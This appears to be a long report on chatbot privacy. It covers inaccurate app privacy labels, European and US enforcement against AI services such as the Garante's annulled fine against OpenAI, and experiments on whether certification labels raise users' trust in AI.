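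The EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, mainly because US intelligence agencies could access Europeans' data. Neither judgment depended on whether companies' declarations were true. The European Commission approved the present Framework in July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the approval. The EU's General Court rejected his challenge in September 2025, and he appealed to the Court of Justice. The approval remains in force unless that court annuls it or the Commission withdraws it. For a chatbot user, a company's place on the list shows that it has made an enforceable promise and renewed it within the past year, but is not evidence that the company keeps the promise.

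### Error and deceit

Many false declarations come from people who don't understand the form. Khandelwal and colleagues emailed 30,000 Android developers about their apps' privacy labels and analysed 307 replies. Of the developers who had changed their answer from collecting nothing to collecting something, 74 percent had realised that other companies' code in their app was gathering data. Another 12 percent didn't understand the process and picked any answer that Google accepted. One developer wrote that "we just keep submitting answers in hopes it's what they are looking for".

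App developers routinely add ready-made code from other companies for advertising, analytics or notifications, and they must disclose whatever that code collects. Xiao and colleagues checked the instructions that 18 popular suppliers gave developers for filling in Apple's label and found that 14 were incomplete, wrong or vague. AppsFlyer, a marketing analytics company, told developers that it did not collect precise location, but the researchers saw exact coordinates arrive at its server. A developer who trusted the instructions would have unknowingly published a false label. *AVP-Inspect* (2026), a later study of apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset, found 658 cases in which an app collected data that its label denied collecting. Outside code was responsible for far more of them than the developers' own code.

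The emailed replies are weak evidence on their own, since only about 1 percent of the developers gave a usable answer and those who had lied were unlikely to write back. The labels themselves are more convincing evidence of mistakes rather than deception. Khandelwal and colleagues compared the labels of about 100,000 apps available in both stores and found that some 22,000 claimed to collect no data in one store but disclosed collection in the other. A developer who wanted to hide the collection would have hidden it in both. More than 4,000 Android apps also listed at least six of the seven possible purposes for their data, which makes an app look worse and suggests that the developer was in a hurry.

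Ignorance doesn't explain every inaccurate label. Xiao and colleagues found 15 apps wrongly labeled as collecting no data, all made by Appy Pie, a company that builds apps for small businesses. One of them, for a beauty clinic, sent the user's precise location to Appy Pie's own server. The app's owner may well not have known, but Appy Pie could hardly attribute this to third-party code.

For chatbots, the most practical way to tell error from deceit is to notify the company and see what it does. OpenAI and xAI removed the trackers in question from ChatGPT and Grok during the study by Bekos and colleagues, who then notified the other companies. The legal chatbot TheLawGPT fixed its tracker. Four companies forwarded the report to the responsible staff, two more acknowledged it, and the researchers mention no other replies. A company that didn't reply isn't necessarily acting in bad faith, but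 if it is still sending out conversation titles a year after being notified, it can no longer call this an oversight.

Whether a false label is deliberate matters less in law than one might expect. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to show that a claim was deceptive, and European regulators can fine a company for negligence. This is reasonable, because users lose the same privacy either way, but the remedies should differ. Clearer forms and honest instructions from suppliers would correct many mistaken labels, but they would do nothing about a company that knows its label is false.

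### Whether a punishable promise is enough

Defenders of self-declaration can accept most of this and still argue that a public promise is useful even if nobody checks it first, because it makes lying an offence. This argument is strongest where outsiders can detect the lie. Anyone with some technical skill can record which trackers a chatbot's website contacts, and people have already filed class actions against OpenAI and Perplexity over such trackers. OpenAI removed the trackers, which fits the argument, although Bekos and colleagues don't establish why.

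The argument is much weaker for promises about servers, because an outsider has almost no chance of noticing a wrongly kept chat there.

Punishing false statements also gives companies a reason to say very little, though less so in Europe, where silence can breach the GDPR's duty of transparency. Ali and colleagues suggest that companies write broad privacy policies for legal cover, whereas disclosing sensitive data collection on a label can reduce an app's downloads. If they are right, legal risk makes companies disclose more, but they list everything they might conceivably do, and users can't tell which parts apply to them.

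A threat of punishment also depends on someone checking, and app labels can be checked with little equipment. Xiao and colleagues tested about 600 apps a day on four iPhones. At that rate, 80 phones could test all 366,685 apps in their collection in about a month. Some apps would refuse to run on a modified phone, as about a fifth did in their study, but Apple controls the phones and the store and could test apps before it publishes their labels.

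Regulators could make chatbot companies' self-declarations more useful by requiring claims that outsiders can test. If a privacy policy listed every tracker on the site and the data each one receives, a regulator could compare the list with a recording of the site's traffic in an afternoon.

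## How regulators investigate and sanction AI services

A regulator might need only an afternoon to find that a company's list of trackers is false, but a decision that holds up in court can take years, because the company has a right to see the charges, answer them and appeal. European cases start with a complaint, a breach or a news story. The regulator then demands information from the company, and it can restrict the service during the investigation if it thinks users are at risk. It then sets out its findings, chooses remedies and, if the company appeals, defends its decision in court.

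Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, took OpenAI through all of these stages over the launch of ChatGPT. The case ran from March 2023 to March 2026 and ended when a court annulled both the fine and the publicity campaign that the Garante had ordered.

### The block on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug in an open-source library made ChatGPT show some users the titles of other people's chats. It may also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards. The Garante learned of the bug from the press. Its decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), put the number of Italians who might have been affected at 440. By then the inquiry covered much more than the bug, because ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy and the Garante suspected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data, did not properly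 inform people about it, and did not check users' ages.

On 30 March the Garante's president signed an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT there. On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, which the table groups by subject.

| What the Garante required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
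| A notice about training that people can read before they sign up | Published one, with links on the home, log-in and sign-up pages |
| Consent or legitimate interest as the legal basis for training, instead of the contract with the user | Chose legitimate interest |
| A way for users and non-users to object to training | Added forms for objecting and for opting out |
| Correction of false information about people, or deletion if correction is impossible | Offered deletion and said it was still researching correction |
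| An age question at sign-up | Refused anyone who gave an age under 13, and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
| A plan for real age checks by 31 May, and the checks themselves by 30 September | Chose Yoti, an outside company that checks identity documents or estimates age from a selfie |
| A media campaign by 15 May, with content the Garante had agreed | Placed an interview and notices in newspapers without that agreement |

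OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, a comment published by the Cross-Border Data Forum (2026), attributes OpenAI's changes to the block. The evidence supports this, since OpenAI made the changes within a month and they match the Garante's list almost item by item. However, most were changes to notices, forms and sign-up screens, which a regulator can check from outside the company.

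### From questions to a fine

The Garante sent OpenAI a first list of questions while ChatGPT was still offline and a second in October. A regulator can demand documents that users never see. The Garante received OpenAI's impact assessment this way and learned that the first draft dated from 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch, although the law requires an assessment beforehand.

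The Garante notified OpenAI of the formal charges on 26 January 2024. OpenAI replied in writing in March and at a hearing in April. It argued that it was a small research organisation that had never planned a major consumer service, and that it had improved its practices quickly once ChatGPT became popular. The Garante answered that a company must comply before it processes personal data, whether or not the product succeeds. It classed the breaches as seriously negligent but not deliberate.

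The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that regulators can fine a company only if it broke the law intentionally or negligently. Luxembourg's regulator had not assessed whether Amazon was at fault when it fined the company 746 million euros in 2021, so a court there annulled the fine in March 2026, although it largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law.

In its decision of 2 November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros, in three parts:

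- 9 million euros for failing to show that it had identified a legal basis before it began training, for poor notices, and for not checking ages
- 5.68 million euros for not running the media campaign as ordered
- 320,000 euros for not reporting the data breach to the Garante (OpenAI had reported it to another regulator, which had no authority over the matter)

The total fine was about 1.6 percent of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023, and the legal maximum of 4 percent would have been about 38 million euros. More than a third of the fine was for disobeying an order, and about 2 percent was for the breach that started the case.

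The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month publicity campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online, explaining how people could object to training or have their data deleted. The campaign could have helped people who had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI had probably collected information about many of them from the web, and they would never see a notice inside the app.

Under Italian law, OpenAI could have closed the case within 60 days by paying half the fine. It appealed instead.

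### Why the Rome court annulled the decision

The appeal automatically suspended the publicity campaign. On 21 March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full 15 million euros. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision. PPC Land, an advertising and privacy trade news site, reported that the court's reasons became public on 28 May.

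The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), deals only with whether the Garante had the power to decide the case. Under the GDPR's one-stop shop rule, a company that handles personal data across the EU answers mainly to one lead regulator, in the country of its main or only EU establishment. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead regulator, and any national regulator can act against it.

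OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT. It incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante brought its charges and more than eight months before the Garante issued the fine.

The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that were over by February 2024. It had sent Ireland's regulator only the matters it considered ongoing, including the accuracy of ChatGPT's output about people. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion about companies that set up a main EU establishment while a case is open. According to the opinion, the case moves to the new lead regulator unless the first regulator has already made its final decision. OpenAI's case was still open in February 2024, so the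 court held that the Garante should have handed over all of it.

The Garante had pointed out that the opinion describes its subject as "mainly" continuing breaches. The judge instead took "mainly" as a sign that the opinion also covers some finished ones. The court added that if the right regulator depended on whether a breach was finished, a judge would have to examine the breach before knowing who was entitled to examine it, and one company could face several regulators over the same service.

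The Garante also argued that the law in force at the time of the breaches should apply. The judge replied that only the facts had changed, not the law, because OpenAI now had an establishment in Ireland. The judge also noted that other European regulators had already sent their ChatGPT files to Dublin.

The Garante had opened the case lawfully, and the court did not fault it for doing so. The court listed exceptions to the one-stop shop, such as urgent provisional measures and cases that affect people in only one country, but found that none applied.

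### What the court did not decide

The court decided the case on jurisdiction, the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, and did not examine the others. It therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training, whether its notices were adequate, whether it should have checked ages, or whether 15 million euros was a fair amount. WSGR, the American law firm that advised OpenAI, announced that its client had prevailed in a "landmark" case and that the court had annulled the entire decision. Both statements are fair, but the announcement doesn't mention that the ruling was about jurisdiction. Canadian regulators did rule on the substance under their own law. According to PPC Land, they found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the outset.

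Lawyers disagree about what happens to the Italian allegations. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish DPC to take them up, writing in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that the case file "merely changes hands". Christakis and Monga doubt in *Establish, Then Escape* (2026) that the DPC can. They argue that a lead regulator's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, so Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before the company was established there. In that case, the Garante would have lost its power to act on the launch, and no other regulator would have gained it.

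The EDPB's opinion gives Ireland a better claim than Christakis and Monga allow, because it provides for the transferred case to continue before the new lead regulator. But the opinion is guidance and can't create a power that the GDPR doesn't contain. The data breach is a strong example for Christakis and Monga, because OpenAI had 72 hours to report it and that deadline passed before the Irish company existed. They suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide the question.

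The Garante has removed its decision from its website, where a notice now says the removal is temporary. It could challenge the judgment before Italy's Court of Cassation, but there appears to be no public report that it has done so.

### What each remedy does for users

| Remedy | What it requires of the company | What users gain |
|---|---|---|
| Warning or reprimand | Nothing immediate: a warning concerns a plan, a reprimand a past breach | Little, beyond a public record that can count against the company later |
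| Order to comply | A specific change by a deadline | Better notices, choices or safeguards, if the regulator checks |
| Ban or temporary block | An end to the processing, which can mean closing the service | Protection for new data at once, but they may lose the service |
| Fine | A payment to the state | No money, though the company has more reason to take care |
| Deletion of data or models | Destruction of what it unlawfully collected or built | Removal of their data, and sometimes of what the company learned from it |
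| Outside assessment | Regular reviews by an independent expert | A check that continues after the case, though they rarely see the results |

A regulator can combine several sanctions. People who want compensation usually have to sue the company themselves, because a fine under the GDPR does not go to the people whose data the company misused.

A block is the quickest remedy, and it also puts pressure on the company. OpenAI lost its Italian market for four weeks and accepted conditions to get it back. Where a company won't negotiate, the block may last much longer. At the start of 2025, the Garante ordered the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data (Garante Privacy, 2026). In March 2026, the Cross-Border Data Forum still described the ban as in force. The order protects people who might otherwise have signed up, but does much less for those who had already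 sent DeepSeek their chats, because an Italian regulator has little means of inspecting servers in China.

Orders to comply are slower, and they work only if someone checks afterwards that the company has complied. One example is the Garante's case against the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot.

### Replika, Character.AI and a Belgian case

| | Replika | Character.AI | Unnamed chatbot app |
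|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Italy's Garante | Italy's Garante | Belgium's data protection authority |
| What started the case | Press reports and the regulator's own checks | The regulator's own initiative | Complaint |
| Main findings | No identified legal basis, poor notices, no age check | Poor notices, late impact assessment, weak protection of minors | No explicit consent for training on sensitive chats, poor notices |
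| Remedy | Temporary block, then a fine of 5 million euros and an order to comply | Fine of 158,000 euros and corrective measures | Reprimand and an order to comply, with daily penalties for delay |
| Date of decision | April 2025 | July 2026 | Published November 2026 |

Replika lets users design a virtual friend, therapist or romantic partner. The Garante blocked it in February 2023, almost two months before it blocked ChatGPT, largely out of concern for children. In June it offered to lift the block on six conditions, which Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) lists. One was a waiting period, so that a child the app had turned away could not immediately try again with an earlier date of birth. Luka, the American company that runs Replika, reported in July 2023 that it had met all six conditions and had set the waiting period at 24 hours.

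In 2025 the Garante found that Replika's age check was still deficient in several respects. It fined Luka 5 million euros and opened a second investigation, into how Luka had trained its model. Luka's appeal was pending when the Garante announced the fine in May 2025.

The questions in the first case had already produced details that users could not have seen. Luka told the Garante that it improved its model with users' reactions to replies and with short pieces of their conversations, after removing names and other identifiers and shuffling the pieces. It also argued that people who volunteer sensitive information to Replika give their explicit consent to its use. This argument would justify almost any use of sensitive information that people volunteer to a chatbot. The decision against Luka may not have depended on this argument, because the articles that the EDPB lists for the case do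 not include the one on sensitive data.

The Belgian authority's decision on an app for creating personalised chatbots bears directly on Luka's argument. The app's maker had trained its model on users' conversations. *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*, published by the Autorité de protection des données on 17 November 2026, reports that the authority accepted legitimate interest as the basis for training on ordinary chats. It did so because training makes the replies more coherent, chatbot users can reasonably expect it, and the company had several safeguards in place. For chats that reveal such things as health, sexual orientation or religious belief, the company needed explicit consent and didn't have it.

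The company had already improved its notice about ordinary chats during the case, so the authority issued a reprimand and gave it four months to deal with the sensitive ones. It pays no penalty if it complies in time, but after that it must pay 1,000 euros a day for each of two failings it hasn't fixed. A year's delay on both would cost it 730,000 euros, over four times Character.AI's fine. This suits a company that is already cooperating, but it does little to punish the past use of people's most private messages. Because the authority didn't name the app, its users may not find out that the decision is about them.

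In the dispute over training, a chatbot company can cite the decision as a regulator's approval of training on ordinary chats without consent, and a campaigner can cite it as proof that sensitive chats need more than an opt-out. Separating ordinary chats from sensitive ones is hard in practice because, as with the invented chatbot Wren, nobody can reliably identify every sensitive message. The parties had 30 days to appeal, and other regulators don't have to follow the Belgian view.

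Character.AI, which lets users, including minors, chat with invented characters, received the smallest fine of the Italian cases. The Garante opened its investigation on 7 November 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert, and decided the case on 3 July 2026. The news agency Radiocor reported that the company had been late in preparing its impact assessment and appointing an EU representative, and that the Garante had also criticised its age checks and safeguards for minors.

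Replika's fine was about 32 times as large as Character.AI's. The findings explain part of the difference. Replika's developer, Luka, had not identified a legal basis for its processing, whereas the articles that Digital Policy Alert lists for Character.AI do not include the one on legal basis. Fines also take turnover into account. Even so, 158,000 euros is a small sum for shortcomings in the protection of children, and users will benefit more from the corrective measures, if they work, than from the fine.

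### Ordering a company to delete its model

An order to stop future processing leaves the company with whatever it has already learned from the data. The FTC has gone further in some American cases. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts after promising to delete them, and that it had misled users about when its face recognition was on. Under the settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures, and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement to the FTC.

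Everalbum paid no fine, because the FTC generally can't impose one for a first deceptive claim. Having to delete its models was therefore the main sanction for breaking its promise. The deletion also addressed the incentive to break it, since a company gains little from unlawful training data if it loses the resulting product.

Amazon's voice assistant Alexa is closer to today's chatbots. In 2023 the FTC and the US Department of Justice alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default and had not fully honoured some parents' deletion requests, for example by keeping written transcripts. The government could seek a penalty because the alleged conduct broke a specific federal rule on children's data, and Amazon agreed to pay 25 million dollars. Amazon also had to delete certain recordings and stop improving its products with data that parents had asked it to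 delete. The order did not require it to destroy Alexa's models.

The FTC's settlement with the period-tracking app Flo required the company to obtain an independent review of its privacy practices, notify affected users, and instruct the companies that had received their data to destroy it. Flo's users could at least find out what had happened, unlike users of the app in the Belgian case.

In April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, South Korea's privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab about 103 million won, then less than 100,000 dollars, in a dispute over training a chatbot on private messages. The company ran an app that analysed people's relationships from messages they uploaded, and it reused those messages to develop Lee Luda, a chatbot with the personality of a 20-year-old woman. It withdrew Lee Luda in January 2021 after complaints about offensive replies and leaks of personal details. Scatter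 Lab's privacy policy had mentioned the development of new services, but the regulator decided that logging in to the app did not amount to agreeing to this use.

The Korean and Belgian decisions are more consistent than their different outcomes suggest. People who talk to a chatbot can expect its maker to learn from the conversation. But Scatter Lab's users had uploaded messages from their partners and friends for a different purpose, and those people hadn't agreed to any use of them.

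European regulators can also order a company to erase unlawfully processed training data or, if lesser measures are not enough, the model itself, as the EDPB confirmed in a December 2024 opinion. Neither the Garante nor the Belgian authority announced such an order in the cases above. The likely obstacle is that deleting a model must be a proportionate response. Everalbum's models depended heavily on its users' photos, but a large language model may depend very little on the chats that a company shouldn't have used, and deleting it would take a service away from millions of people. A regulator could more reasonably require the company to leave those chats out of the next version and retire the old one by a fixed date.

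### One regulator or thirty

Critics say the one-stop shop lets companies choose their regulator. Christakis and Monga use DeepSeek to show how this might work after the Rome judgment. Because DeepSeek has no EU establishment, about a dozen European authorities are investigating it in parallel. If it opened one and had it recognised a month before the first fine, every pending case would have to move to that country. On their reading, it might then be impossible to punish DeepSeek for what it did before the move.

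The usual destination is Ireland, where many large American technology companies already have their EU base. PPC Land describes criticisms of the Irish regulator, including a complaint about Meta filed on the GDPR's first day in 2018 that was still in dispute almost seven years later, and noyb's estimate that Ireland has collected only 0.6 percent of the fines it has imposed on large companies. In September 2025 Ireland appointed a former Meta lobbyist as one of its three data protection commissioners.

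Defenders of the lead-regulator rule say it prevents thirty regulators from reaching different conclusions about one product. The ChatGPT case before the Rome court was an example, since the Garante had kept some of the allegations and sent others to Ireland. The rule can also help users, because a lead regulator's decision applies across the EU, whereas the Garante's block protected only people in Italy. Other national regulators can still influence the outcome. Several objected to Ireland's draft decision on WhatsApp, and the EDPB made Ireland raise the fine, which reached 225 million euros in 2021.

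Ireland has also obtained results without fines. The Cross-Border Data Forum describes how pressure from the DPC led Meta to postpone training on Europeans' public posts for almost a year and to resume only with clearer notices and easier ways to object. In August 2024 the DPC went to court to stop X from using EU users' posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Both outcomes covered the whole EU, but neither produced a ruling on what the law requires, so they give other companies little guidance. By March 2026, the Garante's decision against OpenAI was still the only final decision in Europe on ChatGPT's launch.

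Companies cannot choose their regulator as easily as the critics' scenario implies. Their EU establishment must be genuine, and in OpenAI's case almost eleven months passed between the Irish company's incorporation and its recognition. A national regulator also keeps any case it finishes before a lead regulator takes over. The Garante fined Character.AI less than four months after the Rome judgment, under rules that include the duty to appoint an EU representative, which applies only to companies without an EU establishment. Even after a lead regulator takes over, national regulators keep their emergency powers, the tool that changed ChatGPT fastest, although an emergency measure can then last no more than three months.

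The critics' argument about timing is stronger. A careful investigation of a new AI service takes a year or two, and a company that expects a fine can use that time to set up elsewhere in the EU. Under the Rome court's rule, a thorough regulator is more likely to lose its case than one that hurries. An EU regulation adopted in late 2025 will set deadlines for cross-border investigations from April 2027. This should reduce delays after a transfer but won't establish who can punish earlier conduct.

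The Court of Justice could settle that by ruling that a lead regulator inherits the whole case, including breaches that ended before the company moved to that regulator's country. Companies would still have one regulator, and they could no longer escape a pending fine by moving to Ireland, though they might still get a slower regulator. Alternatively, the court could let the first regulator keep cases about breaches that had already ended, as the Garante wanted. That would reward the regulator that did the work, but judges would have to separate finished breaches from continuing ones, and a company could again face several national fines for one launch.

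## Whether certificates and labels raise users' trust

Few users will read a regulator's decision, but they may notice a seal on a sign-up page. Companies hope the seal will make people more willing to use the service and share personal information with it. Researchers in psychology, marketing and computing have tested this, usually by showing people an AI product with or without a label and comparing their answers. The effect on trust ranged from an increase of more than two points on a seven-point scale to no change. Most of the labels tested were for "trustworthy AI" in general, and few covered only data privacy.

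### How researchers measure trust

The best evidence of trust is behaviour, but behaviour is expensive to observe, and most studies ask questions instead.

| Measure | What participants do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Agree or disagree with statements such as "MyJob is competent" | The label has often just told them the answer |
| Stated intention | Say whether they would use the product | Saying yes costs nothing |
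| Willingness to pay | Say how much more they would pay for a better-labelled product | They rarely have to pay it |
| Reliance | Take advice, hand over a decision, invest money or register | Need, habit and appetite for risk affect it too |

Psychologists also divide trust ratings into cognitive trust, the belief that a system is competent and reliable, and affective trust, the belief that it is honest and means well. Someone who tells a companion app about a divorce probably needs a lot of affective trust.

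Studies use different rating scales, so researchers often report Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual ratings vary). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If a seal has an effect of 0.2, a random person who saw it will give a higher rating than a random person who didn't about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the seal had no effect.

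All four measures can rise for a service that deserves no trust. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, point out that people who overestimate a system's trustworthiness may become less careful, so an experiment that records only an increase isn't enough to determine whether the label helped.

### Labels on imagined services

*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023), an early study, found that labels significantly raised people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it. The effect was stronger in high-stakes situations, such as job applications, than in low-stakes ones, such as music recommendations. The interviews indicated that labels could ease worries about personal data more readily than worries about how well the AI worked, which is encouraging for privacy seals.

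*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that provide the strongest support for labels since then. The researchers borrowed Scharowski's scenarios and asked participants to imagine applying for a job at a company where an AI system called MyJob decides who gets an interview. Some participants saw a label for trustworthy AI, with an explanation of what it meant, and others saw none. A more detailed version of the label also listed seven requirements from an EU expert group, including privacy.

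| Participants | Label | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128, recruited through social media | Simple | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| 232, recruited through social media | Simple | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| The same 232 | Detailed | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| 846 in a UK sample | Detailed | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.64 |

Each figure is the difference, in points on a seven-point scale, from the average score of people who saw no label. The UK row shows simple differences between group averages, and the other rows are also adjusted for how well people thought they understood AI.

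Every effect on trust and intention in the table is positive, but the sizes vary widely between samples. The same simple label on the same imagined system raised intention by 1.10 points in one sample and by 2.21 in another recruited the same way. The team also dropped 38 people from the smaller sample, nearly a quarter of its participants, because they failed an attention check. Both social media samples were young and mostly lived in Germany. The UK sample matched the national population in age, gender and ethnicity, so its figures deserve the most weight. In that sample, the detailed label raised intention by only about a quarter as much as it had in the smaller study.

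The label still had a worthwhile effect in the UK sample, raising average intention from 3.40 to 4.04 (Cohen's d of about 0.43). But 4 is the neutral point of the scale, so the average response moved only from mild reluctance to indifference.

The effect on affective trust was larger, at about 0.8 standard deviations. This measure included whether the system "cares about my well-being", so a panel's approval of a list of criteria seems to have improved people's whole impression of the system, including its motives. If real seals have the same effect, a chatbot company that had only its account registration certified might also find people readier to confide in its chatbot, which the auditor never examined.

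The UK study also tested whether the label's effect depends on the stakes. About half of the participants judged systems for hiring and university admissions, and the rest judged systems that recommend music and television series. Unlike Scharowski's team, de Almeida and colleagues found no significant difference in the label's effect between the two groups. They suggest that people treat a label as a shorthand and assume that the certifier has already considered the risks. Even with 846 participants, though, the comparison is imprecise. The label raised intention by 0.55 points at low stakes, and the data are compatible with an effect at high stakes anywhere from somewhat smaller to twice as large.

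### What a label does to unlabelled rivals

Each UK participant rated two systems. Some saw a label on only one of them, and the rest saw no labels. People who had seen a labelled system rated the unlabelled one 0.29 points lower on competence and were 0.29 points less willing to use it. The drop in affective trust in the unlabelled system was not statistically significant.

People who saw a label rated their intention to use the labelled system about one point higher than their intention to use its rival. Roughly three tenths of that gap came from a drop in the rival's rating. A company that buys the first European seal for a chatbot may therefore gain partly at the expense of competitors who treat chats just as carefully.

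Whether rivals without the seal deserve to lose trust depends on how many good providers have it. Suppose again that 60 percent of providers are bad, and that one good provider in twenty has a seal and no bad one does. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a provider without the seal is good falls from 40 percent to just under 39 percent, so users have little reason to trust it less. If nearly all good providers had the seal, not having one would be strong evidence that a provider is bad.

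The experiment probably exaggerates the penalty as well, because participants were told that the unlabelled system had "not received a certification label", and chatbot companies without a certificate don't announce that.

### Graded labels and the middling rating

Unlike a certificate, which a product either has or lacks, a graded label also distinguishes good products from mediocre ones, as Europe's Nutri-Score does for food. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) tested such a label for data security and privacy. The 102 participants, with an average age of 27, rated imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants first without a label and then with one showing low, intermediate or high protection. Trust rose and anxiety about the AI fell with each higher level of protection. Participants also said they would pay more for a better-protected product.

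Some of the labels were traffic lights and others were text with the same information. Averaged over the levels, text produced more trust and less anxiety, while traffic lights led people to name higher prices. Pfeuffer concludes that text is better suited to increasing trust, but that would be a questionable reason to choose it, because a format that makes people more trusting in general also makes them more trusting of products with poor protection.

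The follow-up, *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), used the traffic light to rate overall trustworthiness. It recruited 100 German speakers in Germany and Austria and showed them imaginary products, each with a picture, an invented brand and, in half the cases, an advertising slogan. As in the earlier study, trust, acceptance and intention to use rose with the level. Participants would pay more to move from yellow to green than from red to yellow, and most to move from red to green. The slogans had no effect. The label did not affect opinions of the brand, though participants saw each brand with its label only once.

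Pfeuffer reports the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit an effect of the label than no effect. For trust, the 2026 figure has 232 digits. This establishes beyond reasonable doubt that participants noticed the difference between red and green and answered accordingly, but it does not show how large the effect would be on a real sign-up page.

In both studies, people rated products without a label about the same as products with a yellow light. In the 2026 study, that was a trust score of about 2.5 out of 5, which is middling compared with the labelled products but slightly negative in absolute terms. Pfeuffer mixed labelled and unlabelled products in the second study, so participants could see when a label was missing, and they still assumed the product was average.

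Pfeuffer seems too harsh in calling it a bias to assume that an unlabeled product is average. The experiment assigned labels at random, so a missing label carried no information and the average was the best guess. The same assumption is a mistake in a real market, where companies decide whether to apply for a label. Economists expect the best company to publish its grade, which leads buyers to conclude that the others are worse. The next best then publishes too, and so on until only the worst has not. This happens only if buyers think less of companies that don't publish.

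If users instead treat a missing label as a yellow rating, a company that expects red does better without a label, and one that expects yellow gains nothing by paying for an audit. Only companies that expect green apply, so the graded label works like an ordinary seal. This reasoning supports Pfeuffer's proposal to make graded labels compulsory more strongly than the ratings do. The obstacle, as Pfeuffer acknowledges, is that nobody yet has objective criteria for assigning an AI product to a level. Privacy might be easier to grade than trustworthiness as a whole, because an auditor can check facts such as a retention period or a training setting.

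The label also had more influence on people who generally trusted AI more and those who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly. If that holds for real services, a graded label would be least useful to people who know little about AI. However, Pfeuffer warns that these people's answers may have been too close to the bottom of the scale to fall much further.

### Experiments where seals changed little

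Asking people to invest money, even imaginary money, tests their trust better than asking them to rate it. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an online banking service. One group had an automated adviser with no further description. A second had one whose processes a reliable agency had certified as unbiased. A third had one with a mathematical proof that it took their preferences into account, and a control group had a certified human adviser.

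Such a proof, called formal verification, covers every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the cases somebody tried. It could establish, for instance, that a customer who wants low risk will always get a low-risk portfolio. The team expected people to trust the certified adviser more than the plain one, and the verified adviser most. But the assurances had almost no effect on trust or any other outcome, except people's sense that they understood how the adviser worked, which may well have been mistaken. Hearing afterwards whether the investment had succeeded or failed did change trust substantially.

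The median investment was 65,000 euros with the verified adviser and 50,000 in the comparison condition. The question in the paper's subtitle, whether verification might be "decisive for investment behavior", is based on this gap. The team presents the gap as descriptive, so it could be due to chance. The abstract gives the inheritance as 10,000 euros, presumably an error for 100,000.

What people say matters to them is a poor guide to whether certificates and labels raise their trust. Tausch and colleagues cite survey data in which about 71 percent of investors who had used automated advisers said professional designations or certification were very important in choosing a financial adviser.

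Adam, Lins and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for such null results in *The Contingent Effects of IS Certifications on the Trustworthiness of Websites*. They tested certificates on ordinary websites in an online study of 191 people and a field experiment with 306. A certificate made a site seem more trustworthy only if the site started below a certain level of trustworthiness, which they call the trust tipping point. Above it, people already had enough reassurance, and the certificate did not increase registrations either. According to Tausch and colleagues, a similar idea was used to explain a 2024 experiment on AI seals that found no general effect.

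The field experiment is valuable because registering is a real decision, but it included only 306 people. Even if they had been divided evenly between versions with and without a certificate, the experiment could reliably have detected only a large change, such as a rise in registrations from 10 to 22 percent. It can't exclude gains of a percentage point or two, which most marketing departments would consider worthwhile.

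If the tipping point exists for chatbots, a seal will raise trust most in an unfamiliar companion app and do little for a service that people already use every day. But unfamiliar apps come from companies with something to hide as well as from honest newcomers, and Edelman's study of website seals found that the dishonest companies can be more eager to apply.

### Who issues the seal

*In seal we trust?*, a 2024 experiment on AI seals by Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, found that seals generally left participants' trust unchanged, but trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. The finding is plausible, though an experiment can't randomly assign people to trust an institution, and those who do may simply be more trusting or pay more attention to official-looking signs. Participants understood seals for verification the least but wanted verification the most, which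 suggests that they liked the idea of proof without knowing what it would show.

The issuer also mattered in other studies. Consumers in *A consumer perspective of AI certification* (Blösser and Weihrauch, 2024) approved more of non-profit certifiers than of for-profit ones. Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) named responsible authorities and their own experience as the main reasons to trust. Several wanted a central body to award AI labels, and one thought users should award them democratically.

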